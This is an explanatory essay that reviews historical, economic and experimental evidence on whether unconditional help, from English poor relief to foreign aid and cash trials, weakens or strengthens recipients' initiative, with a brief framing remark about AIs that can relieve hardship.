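# Does Unconditional Help Create Dependency? The Evidence from Cash, Welfare and Foreign Aid, and What It Implies for a Benevolent AI

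## What it means for help to create dependency

In arguments about welfare, charity and foreign aid, dependency is the harm that help supposedly does by leading people to rely on it and lose the will or ability to provide for themselves. Roosevelt raised this worry during the Depression, in his *Annual Message to the Congress* (1935), and it still shapes policy. Rubio (2026), the US Secretary of State, told the Senate that American foreign aid now favors "investment over dependency".

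Governments, charities, and capable, well-meaning AIs that can relieve hardship have to decide whether to do so. If relief would make people passive, the kind course would be withholding, which means declining to give help that one could give, for the sake of the person who would have received it. Whether withholding is a good idea depends first on whether unconditional help, meaning money, goods or services given without requiring the recipient to do anything in return, does make people passive.

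### Four claims under one word

In *A Genealogy of Dependency* (1994), Fraser and Gordon traced how the word "dependency" came to imply blame. In preindustrial English, to be dependent was to make a living by working for someone else, which most people did and which carried no shame. Fraser and Gordon found no disapproving use of the word in English or American dictionaries before the early twentieth century. With industrial wage labor, earning a wage came to count as independence. People without a wage then stood out, and dependency could mean a flaw in someone's character as well as a relation between two people. Because both meanings survive, a speaker can start by observing that a mother lives on public money and end by judging her willpower, without giving evidence that one follows from the other.

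Behind the blame lie four factual claims, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that people work less while help lasts. Researchers can test this by comparing recipients' paid hours during the months of payment with those of similar people who got nothing. A clear shortfall confirms the claim, but finding none doesn't by itself refute it, because a small study can easily miss one. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) includes 30 recent American trials of regular cash payments that reported effects on employment, and half of those trials had 151 recipients or fewer. In groups of that size, chance alone can hide or mimic a change of several percentage points in the employment rate.

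A more serious claim is that people are worse off after help ends than if they had never received it. Testing this requires data from after the last payment. Suppose a family's income rises by a third for two years, then drops back to the level of families who never had the help. The gain did not last, but the family has not become dependent in this sense. Only a fall below those families in earnings, savings, skills or health would confirm the claim.

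Critics also say that parents pass reliance on to their children. In 1980 Clarence Thomas, later a Supreme Court justice, said that his sister's children felt entitled to the welfare check and had no motivation to do better, a remark Fraser and Gordon quote. Surveys showing that welfare receipt runs in families cannot settle this, because poverty also runs in families and would lead both parent and child to claim welfare without any change in attitudes. A proper test compares parents who got more help for a reason unrelated to the family, such as a change in the law, with parents who got less. If the critics are right, the children of the parents who got more help will draw more assistance as adults.

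In foreign aid, dependency often means that a government answers to donors instead of citizens. A government that gets much of its budget from abroad has less need to tax, and so less need to satisfy taxpayers. Evidence for this claim would have to show that tax collection or attention to voters falls as aid rises, and that the crisis that brought the aid didn't cause the fall. Steady taxes and a parliament that still controlled the budget would count against it. USAFrica's *U.S. replaces foreign aid with investment-focused strategy* (2025) reports that when the United States stopped running foreign aid through USAID in July 2025, Rubio blamed the failure of the old model on national leaders who had "developed an addiction". His charge is against governments, so it could be true even of a country whose people work long hours.

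### Relying on help and being harmed by it

A diabetic who injects insulin every day would die without it, but nobody concludes that insulin has harmed her. During a long course of steroid tablets, the adrenal glands make less of the hormone that the tablets replace, so a patient who stops suddenly can fall dangerously ill. Both patients depend on a drug, but only the second has lost some of her own capacity because of it.

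Barrett (2006), in *Food Aid's Intended and Unintended Consequences*, makes the same distinction for hunger relief, using terms from his earlier work with Erin Lentz and John Hoddinott. A household is dependent if it cannot meet its immediate basic needs without outside assistance. Barrett calls this "positive dependency" when the alternative is destitution, as for a household with no able-bodied adult, and relief agencies intend it. "Negative dependency" arises when meeting today's needs reduces a household's capacity to meet its own needs later. For example, free grain might hold down local prices for so long that farmers stop investing in their land, or neighbors who used to help each other after a bad harvest might stop once they expect relief to do so. Barrett considers the evidence on such harms thin and often contradictory, with many of the best-known accusations resting on anecdotes.

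Official statistics usually measure reliance. In 1997 a US advisory board recommended counting a family as "dependent on welfare" if more than half of its yearly income comes from three programs: TANF, which pays cash to poor families with children; SNAP, which pays for food; and SSI, which pays cash to poor people who are old, blind or disabled. By this measure 3.7 percent of the population, or 12.2 million people, were dependent in 2023, according to *Welfare Indicators and Risk Factors* (HHS, 2026), the US health department's report to Congress. That count includes a blind man living on SSI and a cleaner who works every week but receives $9,000 in wages and $10,000 in benefits. Among TANF recipients, 53.7 percent lived in families where someone was working or looking for work. The measure also tends to rise in recessions, when more people apply, so an increase may mean only that more people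 lost their jobs and received help.

People can also have too little to rely on. ENN's *Dependency and Humanitarian Relief*, a summary of a 2005 report on emergency aid by Paul Harvey and Jeremy Lind, says that relief is seldom regular or transparent enough for anyone to depend on it, and that people whose lives are in danger should be able to. Harvey and Lind also warned that talk of dependency can become an excuse for cutting relief to people in desperate need. Humanitarian Practice Network's *In praise of dependency* borrows the psychologist George Kelly's idea that everyone meets their needs through many dispersed dependencies, and that independence means having a full set of reliable ones. A refugee may have only one food truck to rely on, while an office worker has an employer, a bank, a power company and a doctor.

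### Two reasons to work less

Economists expect a payment to reduce work through two channels. The income effect is the change in work that comes from being richer when the reward for an extra hour stays the same. A person with more money can afford more time off. The substitution effect is the change in work that comes from keeping less of each extra dollar earned. People then take more time off because they lose less income by doing so.

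Under a negative income tax, the government guarantees a minimum payment and reduces it as earnings rise. Leaving aside other taxes and benefits, if the guarantee is $10,000 a year and the payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned (a take-back rate of 50 percent), a woman who earns $12,000 a year receives $10,000 − 0.5 × $12,000, or $4,000. In general, the payment is G − tE, where G is the guarantee, t the take-back rate and E earnings. It reaches zero at the break-even income, G/t, which here is $20,000. Under a guaranteed income, she would instead receive a fixed amount, such as $1,000 a month, however much she earned.

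| | No program | Negative income tax | $1,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment at earnings of $12,000 | $0 | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| Total income | $12,000 | $16,000 | $24,000 |
| Total income if she earns $1,000 more | $13,000 | $16,500 | $25,000 |
| Kept from the extra $1,000 | $1,000 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Income lost if she stops working | $12,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |

Both programs make her richer, so both have an income effect. The negative income tax also halves what she gains from each extra hour of work. If women like her work less under it than women outside it, the difference is the sum of the two effects, and the comparison can't separate them. An economist can assign different guarantees and take-back rates to different families and estimate each effect with a model, but the estimates then depend on the model. The monthly payment has no take-back, so any change in work under it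 is a response to the money itself. It won't necessarily reduce work less, though, because in this example it pays three times as much, and a larger sum should have a larger income effect.

The distinction matters because for decades the best-known evidence came from negative income taxes, which the US government tested in four experiments between 1968 and 1980. In *A Retrospective on the Negative Income Tax Experiments*, by Levine, Watts and colleagues, Harold Watts, one of the original experimenters, described the design as a lump-sum grant combined with a reduced wage, both of which encourage people to work less. He added that a short experiment exaggerates this effect, because people lost less income by not working during those three years and so had a reason to take more time off while the experiment lasted. Work did fall in these experiments, but we can't attribute the whole fall to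 unconditional help.

The result also depends on what the new payment replaces. Riddell and Riddell (2021), in *Welfare versus Work*, found that a negative income tax in Denver and Manitoba increased work among single parents who had previously been on welfare. Its designers meant it to offer stronger incentives to work than traditional welfare.

A guaranteed income might even raise employment. Corinth and Mayhew report its advocates' argument that cash pays for the childcare and bus fares that a job requires. Adding a work requirement, however, can do harm. Agencies often use food-for-work programs to prevent the "dependency syndrome" they fear from free food. Barrett points out that a badly designed program can draw farmers away from their own fields at a critical point in the season. It may then harm local production more than free food does.

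### Why recipients differ from other people

People who receive help already differ from people who do not, so comparing the two groups is misleading. Economists call this problem selection. In Ethiopia, households that get food aid put less labor into their farms. But agencies send food where the rains have failed, and a farmer whose crop has failed has less to do in the field, so the difference does not show that food aid makes farmers idle. Barrett reports that when he, Abdulai and Hoddinott accounted for rainfall, household characteristics and similar factors, the negative link between aid and farm labor disappeared, and in some cases turned mildly positive.

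A statistical correction of this sort covers only measured differences. Rainfall is recorded, but a farmer's bad back or quarrel over land may not be. A randomized trial accounts for both measured and unmeasured differences. Researchers draw lots among eligible people, give the help to the winners, and follow the losers as a control group, which gets nothing or only a token sum. A bad back doesn't affect a farmer's chance of winning, so in large groups bad backs are about equally common among winners and losers. If the winners later work less than the losers, by more than chance would explain, the help caused it.

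A lottery doesn't always produce comparable groups. Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments*, compared the two groups at the start of the old experiments and found that they differed in Gary, Indiana, and in Seattle, which suggests that the random assignment broke down there. Even if the lottery works, attrition, the loss of participants before the final survey, can make the groups differ. Corinth and Mayhew note that a recent trial in Los Angeles, which paid 3,202 people $1,000 a month for a year, lost 55 percent of its original sample. If the people doing worst dropped out of one group more than the other, the final comparison is off by an unknown amount.

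Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, avoided most of these problems. They randomly assigned 1,000 low-income adults in two US states to receive $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others to receive $50 a month. The payments did not shrink if people earned more, and 96 percent of participants answered the final survey.

### Hours of work and agency

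Trials report employment and hours because these are fairly easy to count. But people who fear that help makes recipients passive are worried about agency, meaning a person's ability and will to set goals and act on them. Hours can fall without any loss of agency. Suppose four recipients each give up ten hours of paid work a week. One watches television, another takes a nursing course, a third looks after a baby, and the fourth turns down extra warehouse shifts while she waits for a better job. Their payroll data would look the same, but only the first fits the picture of a person made passive by help. Long hours are also weak evidence of agency, since a man who takes a dangerous night shift because the rent is due works more without gaining any control over his life.

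Researchers do not agree on what counts as work. Corinth and Mayhew found that some of the American pilots counted unpaid caregiving at home as employment, so the same mother could be classified as employed in one study and out of work in another.

What people do with the freed time therefore matters a lot, and it varies. Levine and colleagues recount that in the negative income tax experiments, some of the lost hours went into longer job searches, and many came from women who returned to paid work more slowly after an absence. In Seattle and Denver, more adults took up continuing education. Watts said, as an anecdote, that he could not recall anyone who took the grant and "sat on the porch and whittled for three years". Riddell and Riddell found that families on the payment in Manitoba did less paid work and more household production, and reported being happier.

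Vivalt and colleagues collected time diaries through a phone app and found that recipients spent the freed time mostly on leisure. Time spent on childcare or looking for work hardly changed, and there were only hints that younger recipients got more education. If people had been using the money to hold out for better jobs, their jobs should have improved, but the researchers could rule out even small improvements in job quality.

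*Key Findings*, a summary of the same trial by OpenResearch, which ran it, nonetheless says that cash can increase people's agency over their employment decisions. Both statements could be true, since a person may choose leisure deliberately and for good reason. Time diaries can't show whether agency increased. Researchers would have to measure it directly, such as by whether people persist at something difficult, how much control they feel over their lives, what they aspire to, and how much say they have in decisions at home.

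## The case that unconditional help weakens initiative

In 1834, a royal commission concluded that poor relief was destroying agency among English farm laborers. Under the Poor Law, each parish taxed the occupiers of local property to support people who could not earn a living. From the 1790s, magistrates in much of southern England also guaranteed laborers a minimum weekly income, which rose with the price of bread and the size of the family. If a man's wages fell short, the parish paid the difference. The *Poor Law Commissioners' Report of 1834*, which the economist Nassau Senior wrote with Edwin Chadwick, is the best-known attack on this system.

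### Wage supplements in England before 1834

In Coggeshall, Essex, the scale entitled a family with four children to 11 shillings and sixpence (11s. 6d.) a week. A good laborer on piecework earned 10s., and the parish added 1s. 6d. A less able worker earned 8s. and got 3s. 6d. A man nobody would employ got the full 11s. 6d. All three families ended the week with the same income, so the take-back rate was 100 percent.

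Senior concluded from cases like this that a man gains nothing by working hard if he loses nothing by being idle. "In abolishing punishment, we equally abolish reward," he wrote. He also argued that the allowance damaged laborers' character over the years, so that they lost their skill, thrift and honesty, and their children grew up in idleness.

Senior's best evidence came from comparing parishes' answers when the commission asked whether local laborers were better or worse workers than before. He saw that uniform complaints would prove little, since people often disparage the present. But the complaints came mainly from rural parishes that paid the allowance, while respondents in other rural parishes often reported that diligence was unchanged and skill had improved. He also had striking cases, such as four healthy young men at Eastbourne who were getting 12 to 14 shillings a week from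 the parish and turned down threshing at 2s. 6d. a day plus ale. Six days of threshing would have paid 15 shillings, so a week's hard labor would have gained them between one and three shillings.

Some laborers were worse off for having shown initiative. William Williams, a wagoner, had saved about £70 and owned two cows, a sow and ten pigs. When his employer let him go, no farmer would hire him until he had spent it all, because farmers preferred to hire men whom the parish would otherwise have to support. A laborer named Stanton, asked whether some men liked the system because it let them be idle, conceded that they might, and added, "when a man has his spirit broken, what is he good for?"

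Senior's material supports the claim about incentives better than the claim about character. He conceded that parish relief did not necessarily make factory workers less efficient, because their employers supervised them closely and paid them by the piece. If relief had corrupted the men's character, they should have worked less efficiently in the factories too. In Cholesbury, where the tax that funded relief had driven nearly all the land out of cultivation, the rector proposed dividing the land among the able-bodied paupers. He expected them to be able and willing to support themselves within two years.

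### What historians made of the evidence

For more than a century, historians accepted the commission's verdict that the old system had demoralized the working class. Blaug described them as unanimous in *The Myth of the Old Poor Law and the Making of the New* (1963). In *The Poor Law Report Reexamined* (1964), he argued that the evidence did not show that the system had made farm workers less efficient or lowered their wages. He saw the payments as a response to unemployment and very low wages in a backward part of a growing economy.

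The inquiry was weak. According to The Peel Web's *The 1832 Commission of Enquiry into the operation of the Poor Laws*, only 10 percent of the questionnaires came back, and the investigators started from the hypothesis that allowances were harmful. Senior thought perhaps half the returns were worthless, and he had outlined his report before the printers had set most of the evidence. He argued that with thousands of witnesses, individual prejudices would tend to cancel out. But prejudices cancel out only if they differ, and most of his testimony about laborers' habits came from people he described as "the higher orders of society".

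Selection was also a problem. The economic historian George Boyer points out that relief was highest in the grain-growing south and east, where farms needed many workers at harvest and few in winter. Large farmers dominated the parish meetings that ran relief, so they could lay men off in the slack season and leave shopkeepers and other taxpayers to share the cost of feeding them. Laborers without winter work could therefore look idle even if relief had not made them less willing to work.

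Parliament responded to the commission with the Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834, which required able-bodied applicants to enter a workhouse. *Welfare Reform, 1834* (Clark and Page, 2008) uses the resulting cuts to test Senior's claim. Parishes that had spent more than £0.60 a year per resident cut their spending from £1.07 to £0.68 on average, while spending in the others hardly changed. If relief had only moved money from landowners to the poor, each £1 saved should have raised farm rents by £1. If it had also made laborers lazy, rents should have risen by more, because farmers would get better work for the wages they paid.

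Across 2,207 rural parishes, rents rose by about £0.25 for each £1 saved on relief. Clark and Page infer that much of the relief had subsidized wages, and that farmers had to make up the difference when it was cut. The figure depends on how they adjust for differences between parishes. Without those adjustments it is about £1, which would make relief a plain transfer. Neither result points to a large hidden cost from idleness. Clark and Page do note Boyer's finding that the Poor Law raised birth rates, which supports one of the old charges against it.

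Green, Mesevage and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The new poor law and the health of the population of England and Wales* that the cuts raised deaths among children aged one to four by 8 to 10 percent. King's College London's *New study links 19th Century poor law to rising child mortality* (2025) reports that the loss of allowances for larger families was a key factor.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

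Senior's evidence failed, but that doesn't refute his reasoning about incentives. In "The Samaritan's Dilemma" (1975), the economist James Buchanan restated that reasoning as a game between a helper, who gives or refuses, and a recipient, who works more or works less. Sescon reproduces the payoffs in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*. Each cell lists the helper's payoff first, on a scale from 1 for a player's least favorite outcome to 4 for the favorite.

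| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| Helper gives | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Helper refuses | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The helper gets a higher payoff by giving whether the recipient works more (4 instead of 2) or less (3 instead of 1). The recipient can see this, so he expects help either way. With help, he gets 3 for working more and 4 for working less, so he works less. Neither can then do better by changing course alone, so this outcome is an equilibrium, and the helper gets 3 instead of the 4 he would get if the recipient worked more.

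She could threaten to help only if he works. If he believed her, he would work, because he would get 3 by working and receiving help, but 1 with neither. But if he doesn't work, she gets 3 by helping and 1 by refusing, so she will help, and he knows this. Schmidtchen, in *To Help or not to Help*, calls this a problem of time inconsistency, meaning that she won't later want to carry out the policy she would like to announce beforehand. He considered punishing the recipient over repeated rounds and changing the order of play, and concluded that only handing the decision to an agent works. A charity, for instance, might employ an official who has to follow its rules even when the official feels sorry for the applicant.

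Buchanan also described a passive version, in which the helper would rather not give if the other person is working but can't bear to leave him destitute. This game has two stable outcomes: either he works and she gives nothing, or he works less and she supports him. He prefers the second, and can get it if he can stop working before she decides.

Buchanan assumed that the recipient is able to work, expects the help, and prefers to work less once he has it. He did not assume that help changes the recipient's character, since the same man would work if he knew the helper would refuse. He criticized the helper's character instead. According to ProMarket's account of the essay, he thought modern people had become too "soft" to bear the short-run pain of refusing.

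The assumption about preferences fails when help makes work more productive. Sescon describes a farmer who works four hours a day on a small plot and has other land that he can't afford to farm. With a small tractor and some training, he might work eight hours. If he had no spare land, he might rent out the tractor and work less. In the first case, his 3 and 4 in the top row swap, and both players get their favorite outcome. Sescon's data on Philippine households fit both patterns. Gifts and remittances generally went with shorter hours, but among the people who worked hardest they went with longer ones. These are correlations, so they may partly reflect relatives sending money to people who had lost work.

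The payoffs also only rank the outcomes, so a recipient who gives up two hours of work a week and one who gives up forty could have the same table. The recipient's favorite outcome is being helped while working less. If the helper could make her threat to withhold help credible, he would drop from 4 to 3 and she would gain. Withholding is meant to be for his sake, so the case for it also needs the premise that the easier choice will leave him worse off in ways he doesn't take into account.

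### Murray on short-run choices

In *Losing Ground* (1984), Charles Murray argued that American welfare reforms of the 1960s made it profitable for poor people to act in ways that would harm them in the long run, and then hid that harm by softening its effects.

His main illustration is an invented couple, Harold and Phyllis, who have just left high school. They are poor and unremarkable, neither especially hardworking nor lazy, and Phyllis is pregnant. In 1960 she can apply for Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), then the main cash program for poor families. But the payment is small, she would lose it if Harold moved in, and it would fall by a dollar for each dollar she earned. So Harold takes a minimum-wage job in a laundry and they marry.

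By 1970 the benefits are larger and come with food stamps and free medical care. Phyllis can keep part of anything she earns. In 1968 the Supreme Court struck down the rule that cut off a mother who lived with a man, so Harold can move in, and his wages don't count against her benefits as long as they don't marry. He can marry her and work forty hours a week in a hot laundry, or stay single, live with her, work little, and have more money to spend. Murray argues that the second choice is the sensible one in 1970, even though Harold is the same man who would have married in 1960. They are worse off later, when he is thirty with no work record and she has no husband to rely on.

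In *Losing Ground Two Years Later* (1986), Murray took the argument beyond incentives. He described welfare dependency as "a state of mind" as much as an economic condition, in which welfare in some way debilitates people with latent intelligence and initiative. He argued that this happens partly through changes in what he called status rewards. A man in a menial job earns respect as well as wages if his neighbors say he takes care of his own, but loses respect if they call him a chump. On this view, once enough men like Harold stop working, the next young man has less reason to start, even if his own benefits are no higher.

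This is a claim about character, but Murray blamed the rules for the change. He also denied that it applied to poor people in general, writing that many in the inner cities had "nothing broken in them that needs fixing". His most serious charge was a hypothesis, since he admitted that researchers had no good measure of the state of mind he was describing. He suggested long interviews with 100 people who had depended on welfare in 1970.

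Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a senator and social scientist, accepted that incentives of this kind exist but thought them weak. Crisis Magazine's *Charles Murray & His Critics* quotes a lecture in which he said that AFDC probably increased the number of single-parent households "somewhat", and accused Murray of making large claims without foundations. Harold and Phyllis are an invented couple, so their example can show which way the rules push but not how many real couples respond. Research on how long families stayed on welfare, and on the 1996 reform that replaced AFDC, provides more direct evidence on that question.

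Much of Harold's temptation also came from conditions attached to the help. AFDC payments shrank as Phyllis earned more, and the couple fared better under its rules if they stayed unmarried. A flat payment that ignored both earnings and marriage would remove those two pressures and leave only the income effect. Murray proposed, as a thought experiment, abolishing all federal income support for working-age people. But his *In Our Hands* (2006) proposed replacing the welfare state with a grant of $10,000 a year to every adult, which suggests he didn't think cash itself ruined people.

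### Moyo on aid to governments

In *Dead Aid* (2009), the Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo applied the argument to foreign aid. She criticized the large, regular flow of grants and cheap loans to African governments from other governments and bodies such as the World Bank. She did not include emergency relief or the work of charities in her criticism.

Moyo argued that aid creates a self-reinforcing cycle. It gives officials money they can steal or use to reward supporters, which keeps corrupt governments in power. These governments manipulate courts and regulations for their own benefit, which deters investors. Less investment means fewer jobs and more poverty, and donors respond with more aid. In her account, aid also weakens taxation, which reduces citizens' control over their government. She added that large inflows of foreign money can push up prices and the exchange rate, making a country's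 exports harder to sell.

Aid can also stifle enterprise directly. Moyo imagines an African who makes 500 mosquito nets a week and employs ten people, each supporting fifteen or more relatives. A film star then persuades Western governments to send 100,000 free nets. These protect people from malaria, but they put the maker out of business because, despite his initiative, he cannot compete with free nets. When the donated nets wear out a few years later, there is no local maker to replace them.

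Moyo proposed that donors telephone African governments one by one and tell them that aid would end for good in five years. Governments would then have to raise money by selling bonds, attracting foreign investment and expanding trade, all of which depend on convincing outsiders that they will use the money well. In Buchanan's terms, she wanted donors to make a commitment they couldn't reverse. But her claim is about institutions, so it gives no reason to think that a farmer who received $500 would stop farming. Even for governments, selection makes the claim hard to test, as it does in regressions of growth on aid.

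### Easterly on planners

In *The White Man's Burden* (2006), the former World Bank economist William Easterly mainly blamed donors for aid's failures, though he is often grouped with Moyo. He complained that the West had spent $2.3 trillion on foreign aid over five decades and still had not got twelve-cent medicines to children dying of malaria.

Easterly blamed planners, his term for officials who set grand goals from above and answer to the politicians and taxpayers who fund them. A shop that sells bad shoes loses its customers, and a mayor who neglects the drains may lose the next election. But if an aid agency builds a clinic and no drugs arrive, the patients can't take their money elsewhere or vote the agency out. The agency may never learn of the failure, and it can still report to its donors that it built a clinic. Easterly contrasted planners with searchers, who try things on a small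 scale, find out whether people want them, and bear the consequences if they don't. Many of his searchers are poor people themselves, so his argument assumes that poor people have initiative.

Easterly also used mosquito nets as an example. In Malawi, a nonprofit sold subsidized nets to mothers through clinics for 50 cents and let the nurses keep a few cents from each sale, which gave them a reason to keep nets in stock. He contrasted this with a free distribution in Zambia, where most recipients did not use the nets. These were different programs in different countries, so price may not explain the difference. Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas tested the effect of price directly in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?* (2010) by randomly varying what Kenyan clinics charged pregnant women for a net. Women who got a free net were no less likely to use it than women who paid, and raising the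 price from zero to 60 cents cut the share who took one by 60 percentage points.

The Kenyan result counts against charging for nets, but it doesn't refute Easterly's point about feedback. As one remedy, he suggested giving poor people vouchers to spend with whichever agency served them best. An agency that delivered useless goods would then lose income, as the shoe shop does, and the poor would still get help.

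## The case that help strengthens initiative

The economist Jeffrey Sachs, Easterly's main opponent in the dispute over aid, thinks that the poorest people lack money rather than initiative. In his view, they are usually like Sescon's farmer, who had spare land but no tractor, because they can't afford the things that would make their work pay.

### The poverty trap

A poverty trap is a state in which being poor prevents the saving or investment needed to stop being poor. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a year from casual farm labor and her family needs $980 of it for food, fuel and shelter, leaving $20 to save. A cow costs $500 and would bring in $160 a year from milk and calves after the cost of feed. It would pay for itself in just over three years, but she would need 25 years to save for it. About every fourth year someone in the family falls ill, and the $80 treatment takes everything she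 has saved. No bank will lend to her because she owns nothing it could seize, so she could work hard and plan carefully all her life without ever being able to buy a cow.

Now someone gives her a cow, and her income rises to $1,160. Each year she sets aside $50 to replace the cow when it dies in ten years, and $20 for illness. That leaves $110 a year beyond the family's basic needs, where before she had nothing left over. The gain lasts because the cow keeps producing and she can afford to replace it. If she saves the $110 too, she can buy a second cow in the fifth year. A gift of $100 would have left her $400 short, with no way to save the rest.

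This woman already saves all she can, so withholding the cow would not teach her thrift. Once she has the cow, the income effect may still lead her to turn down some farm labor, but she will also have the work of looking after it, which pays better.

*Ending Africa's Poverty Trap* (Sachs, McArthur and colleagues, 2004) applied the same reasoning to 33 countries in tropical Africa, where 617 million people lived on an average of 74 cents a day. A country's capital includes its roads, machines, power lines and trained workers. It wears out, and a growing population has to share it among more people. Income per person rises only if people save enough to make up for both.

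In a simple version of the model, each person's share of the capital is k, and each dollar of capital produces A dollars of output a year. People save a fraction σ of the income left after basic needs. If k<sub>P</sub> is the capital that just covers those needs, yearly saving per person is σA(k − k<sub>P</sub>). Population growth (n) and wear (d) reduce each person's share by (n + d)k. The two are equal at the threshold:

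k<sub>T</sub> = σAk<sub>P</sub> / (σA − (n + d))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that basic needs take $500 per person a year, each dollar of capital yields 50 cents a year, and people save a fifth of what is left after basic needs. If population growth of 2 percent and wear of 4 percent reduce capital per person by 6 percent a year, a country needs more than $2,500 of capital per person to grow. A country with $2,000 per person saves $100 and loses $120, so it gets poorer, while one with $3,000 saves $200, loses $180 and grows.

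Sachs and his co-authors described two forces besides low saving that can keep a country poor. Capital may produce little until there is enough of it, since a factory needs electricity, a port and workers who can read. Very poor parents also tend to have more children, partly because they expect some to die and will need the others in old age. They proposed a "big push" of aid-funded public investment in well-governed countries, large enough to carry them past the threshold. Sachs later tried a version in the Millennium Villages project.

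### Growth in the poorest countries

If poor countries were in a poverty trap, they should have stagnated while others grew. Easterly (2006), in *Reliving the 50s*, checked this with income records for 125 countries. From 1950 to 2001, income per person rose 2.25-fold in the fifth of countries that started poorest and 2.47-fold in the rest, a difference that chance could explain. Chad did not grow at all, but Botswana, the fourth poorest country in 1950, became 13 times richer.

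After 1985, the period Sachs drew his evidence from, the poorest countries did grow about 1.1 percentage points a year more slowly than the others. But 11 of the 28 poorest countries in 1985 had not been in the poorest fifth in 1950. A trap that keeps poor countries poor doesn't explain why those 11 fell behind.

Easterly also argued that Africa had already had a big push. Between 1970 and 1994, the governments of 22 African countries spent $342 billion on public investment and received $187 billion in aid, but income per person did not grow. Sachs could answer that this was too little, since the aid averages only about $340 million per country per year. That reply is hard to test unless someone says in advance how large a push has to be, because any failure could otherwise count as a push that was too small.

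Easterly's figures are strong evidence against the claim that poor countries can't grow without aid. They are much weaker evidence about households, because a country's average income can double while millions of its people still can't afford a cow.

### The cost of a cow

The best-known evidence for a poverty trap among households comes from Bangladesh. In 2007 the charity BRAC randomly chose groups of villages and gave their poorest women an asset worth about $490, adjusted for local prices. Nine in ten chose a cow. They also got training and some support with living costs. Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do People Stay Poor?*, followed the recipients for 11 years and estimated a threshold of $504 in total assets, including the gift, slightly more than the $488 price of a typical cow. Women above the threshold tended to build up more assets, while those below it tended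 to slide back into poverty. A cart might make the difference, since a woman with a cow could struggle to sell its milk without a way to take it to market.

The evidence for the threshold comes from comparing women who already owned different assets, such as a cart, and the lottery that gave out the cows did not assign those differences. Karlan, Raswan and Udry (2026), in *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps*, looked for a threshold in seven similar programs and found none. They then reanalyzed the Bangladeshi data. About half of the women who had reported owning nothing before the gift counted as above the threshold only because cows cost more where they lived. These women may have prospered because they lived in better places for raising cattle. The threshold also depended on how the original analysis took logarithms of assets that were sometimes zero. Balboni and her co-authors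 had in effect added 1,000 taka (about $54) to every household's assets. When Karlan and colleagues added 100 taka instead, the threshold disappeared.

They did confirm that the program produced large average gains in assets, income and consumption. So there is still a case for giving people a cow even if there is no poverty trap. If there is no threshold they have to cross to escape poverty, a smaller gift should also do some good.

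Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2026) have replied with a note on how households differ, since an average can hide a trap that affects only some of them. In *Escaping the Poverty Trap*, Jee used 27 randomized trials of cash and assets in 17 countries to estimate how many households are trapped. About 60 percent of the trials showed signs of a trap, but on average only about a quarter of households were in one. Some of the others were productive enough to escape poverty without help, and some would fall back into it after a gift of any size. These estimates depend heavily on a model, because Jee had to infer each household's ability from a few years of earnings.

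*Poverty Traps*, a review of the field by Bandiera, Burgess and colleagues (2026), finds good evidence for traps in some simple rural economies and inconclusive evidence in more advanced ones. Among Ethiopian herders, a family needs 15 to 20 cattle before it can move with the seasons to better pasture. Where people can earn a living in many ways, they may find small steps out of poverty that a herder doesn't have.

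IFPRI's *Can simpler cheaper poverty graduation programs still deliver* (2026) describes a cheaper program in rural Ethiopia, with smaller transfers and less support, that brought modest gains in savings and livestock income but no lasting rise in consumption. A threshold would explain that result, but so would the simpler idea that small gifts have small effects.

### Other routes from help to effort

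Help might also increase effort where there is no trap. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a long trial in Kenya, describes several ways this could happen.

One way help can strengthen initiative is by acting as insurance. A farmer close to hunger may avoid a profitable crop because a single failure would leave the family without food. If she knows that help will come after a failure, she can take the risk. Bandiera and her co-authors describe an experiment in flood-prone parts of Bangladesh, in which a lender promised households before planting that they could have an emergency loan if a flood came. The households invested more, and farm output rose by 19 percent overall and by 35 percent in areas that had no flood. Only 3 to 5 percent of households took the loan, so most of the gain came from knowing it was available. Borrowers had to repay, however,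 and a free payment after every loss might also make people less careful to avoid losses.

Help may also strengthen initiative by relieving worry, though this is less certain. The theory is that urgent money problems take up attention that people need for their work. When researchers randomly varied when workers at an Indian factory were paid, those paid earlier produced about 5 percent more, and the poorest produced over 10 percent more. But attempts to repeat the theory's original laboratory experiments mostly found weak effects or none, and a cash trial in Liberia barely changed people's performance on mental tests. Bandiera and colleagues conclude that poverty's effect on adults' thinking is modest and mostly temporary.

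The evidence on depression is stronger. Trials in poorer countries show that treating mental illness improves people's capacity to work, and cash reduced reported depression in the Kenyan trial. But neither result shows that cash increases work by relieving depression. In northern Kenya, people with severe symptoms gained little from a program of assets and training, so they may need treatment along with material help.

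Money can also pay for looking for work. In rural Bangladesh, researchers offered households a grant or loan worth about a bus fare to encourage someone to look for seasonal work elsewhere. Many went, and they were more likely to go again in later years without any offer. The poorest had stayed at home because a failed trip could have ruined them. But the researchers offered this money for travel, so the experiment doesn't show that people would spend unrestricted cash on fares. Vivalt and her co-authors also did not find that Americans used cash to hold out for better jobs.

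Finally, recipients' spending can create work for other people. If a village shopkeeper has spare time and stock, new customers give her more to do, and she may hire a neighbor who got no payment. This works only if the village can supply more. If every field is in use and every carpenter is busy, the extra spending raises prices instead. A trial that compares recipients with their neighbors will miss the gain in work, because the neighbors share in it.

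### Sachs on his critics' own scholarships

In *Aid Ironies*, Sachs replied to Moyo and Easterly partly by saying that they had received help themselves. Moyo had reportedly held scholarships to Harvard and Oxford, and the National Science Foundation had supported Easterly's graduate training. Sachs approved of that help but accused both of trying to "pull up the ladder" behind them.

The charge of hypocrisy doesn't apply to Moyo, who was attacking aid to governments and had exempted charity. Scholarships also prove little about unconditional help, since universities select recipients for ability and expect them to study. But nobody supposes that a graduate grant ruined Easterly's initiative, so anyone who thinks a free bed net will ruin a Malawian farmer's initiative has to explain the difference.

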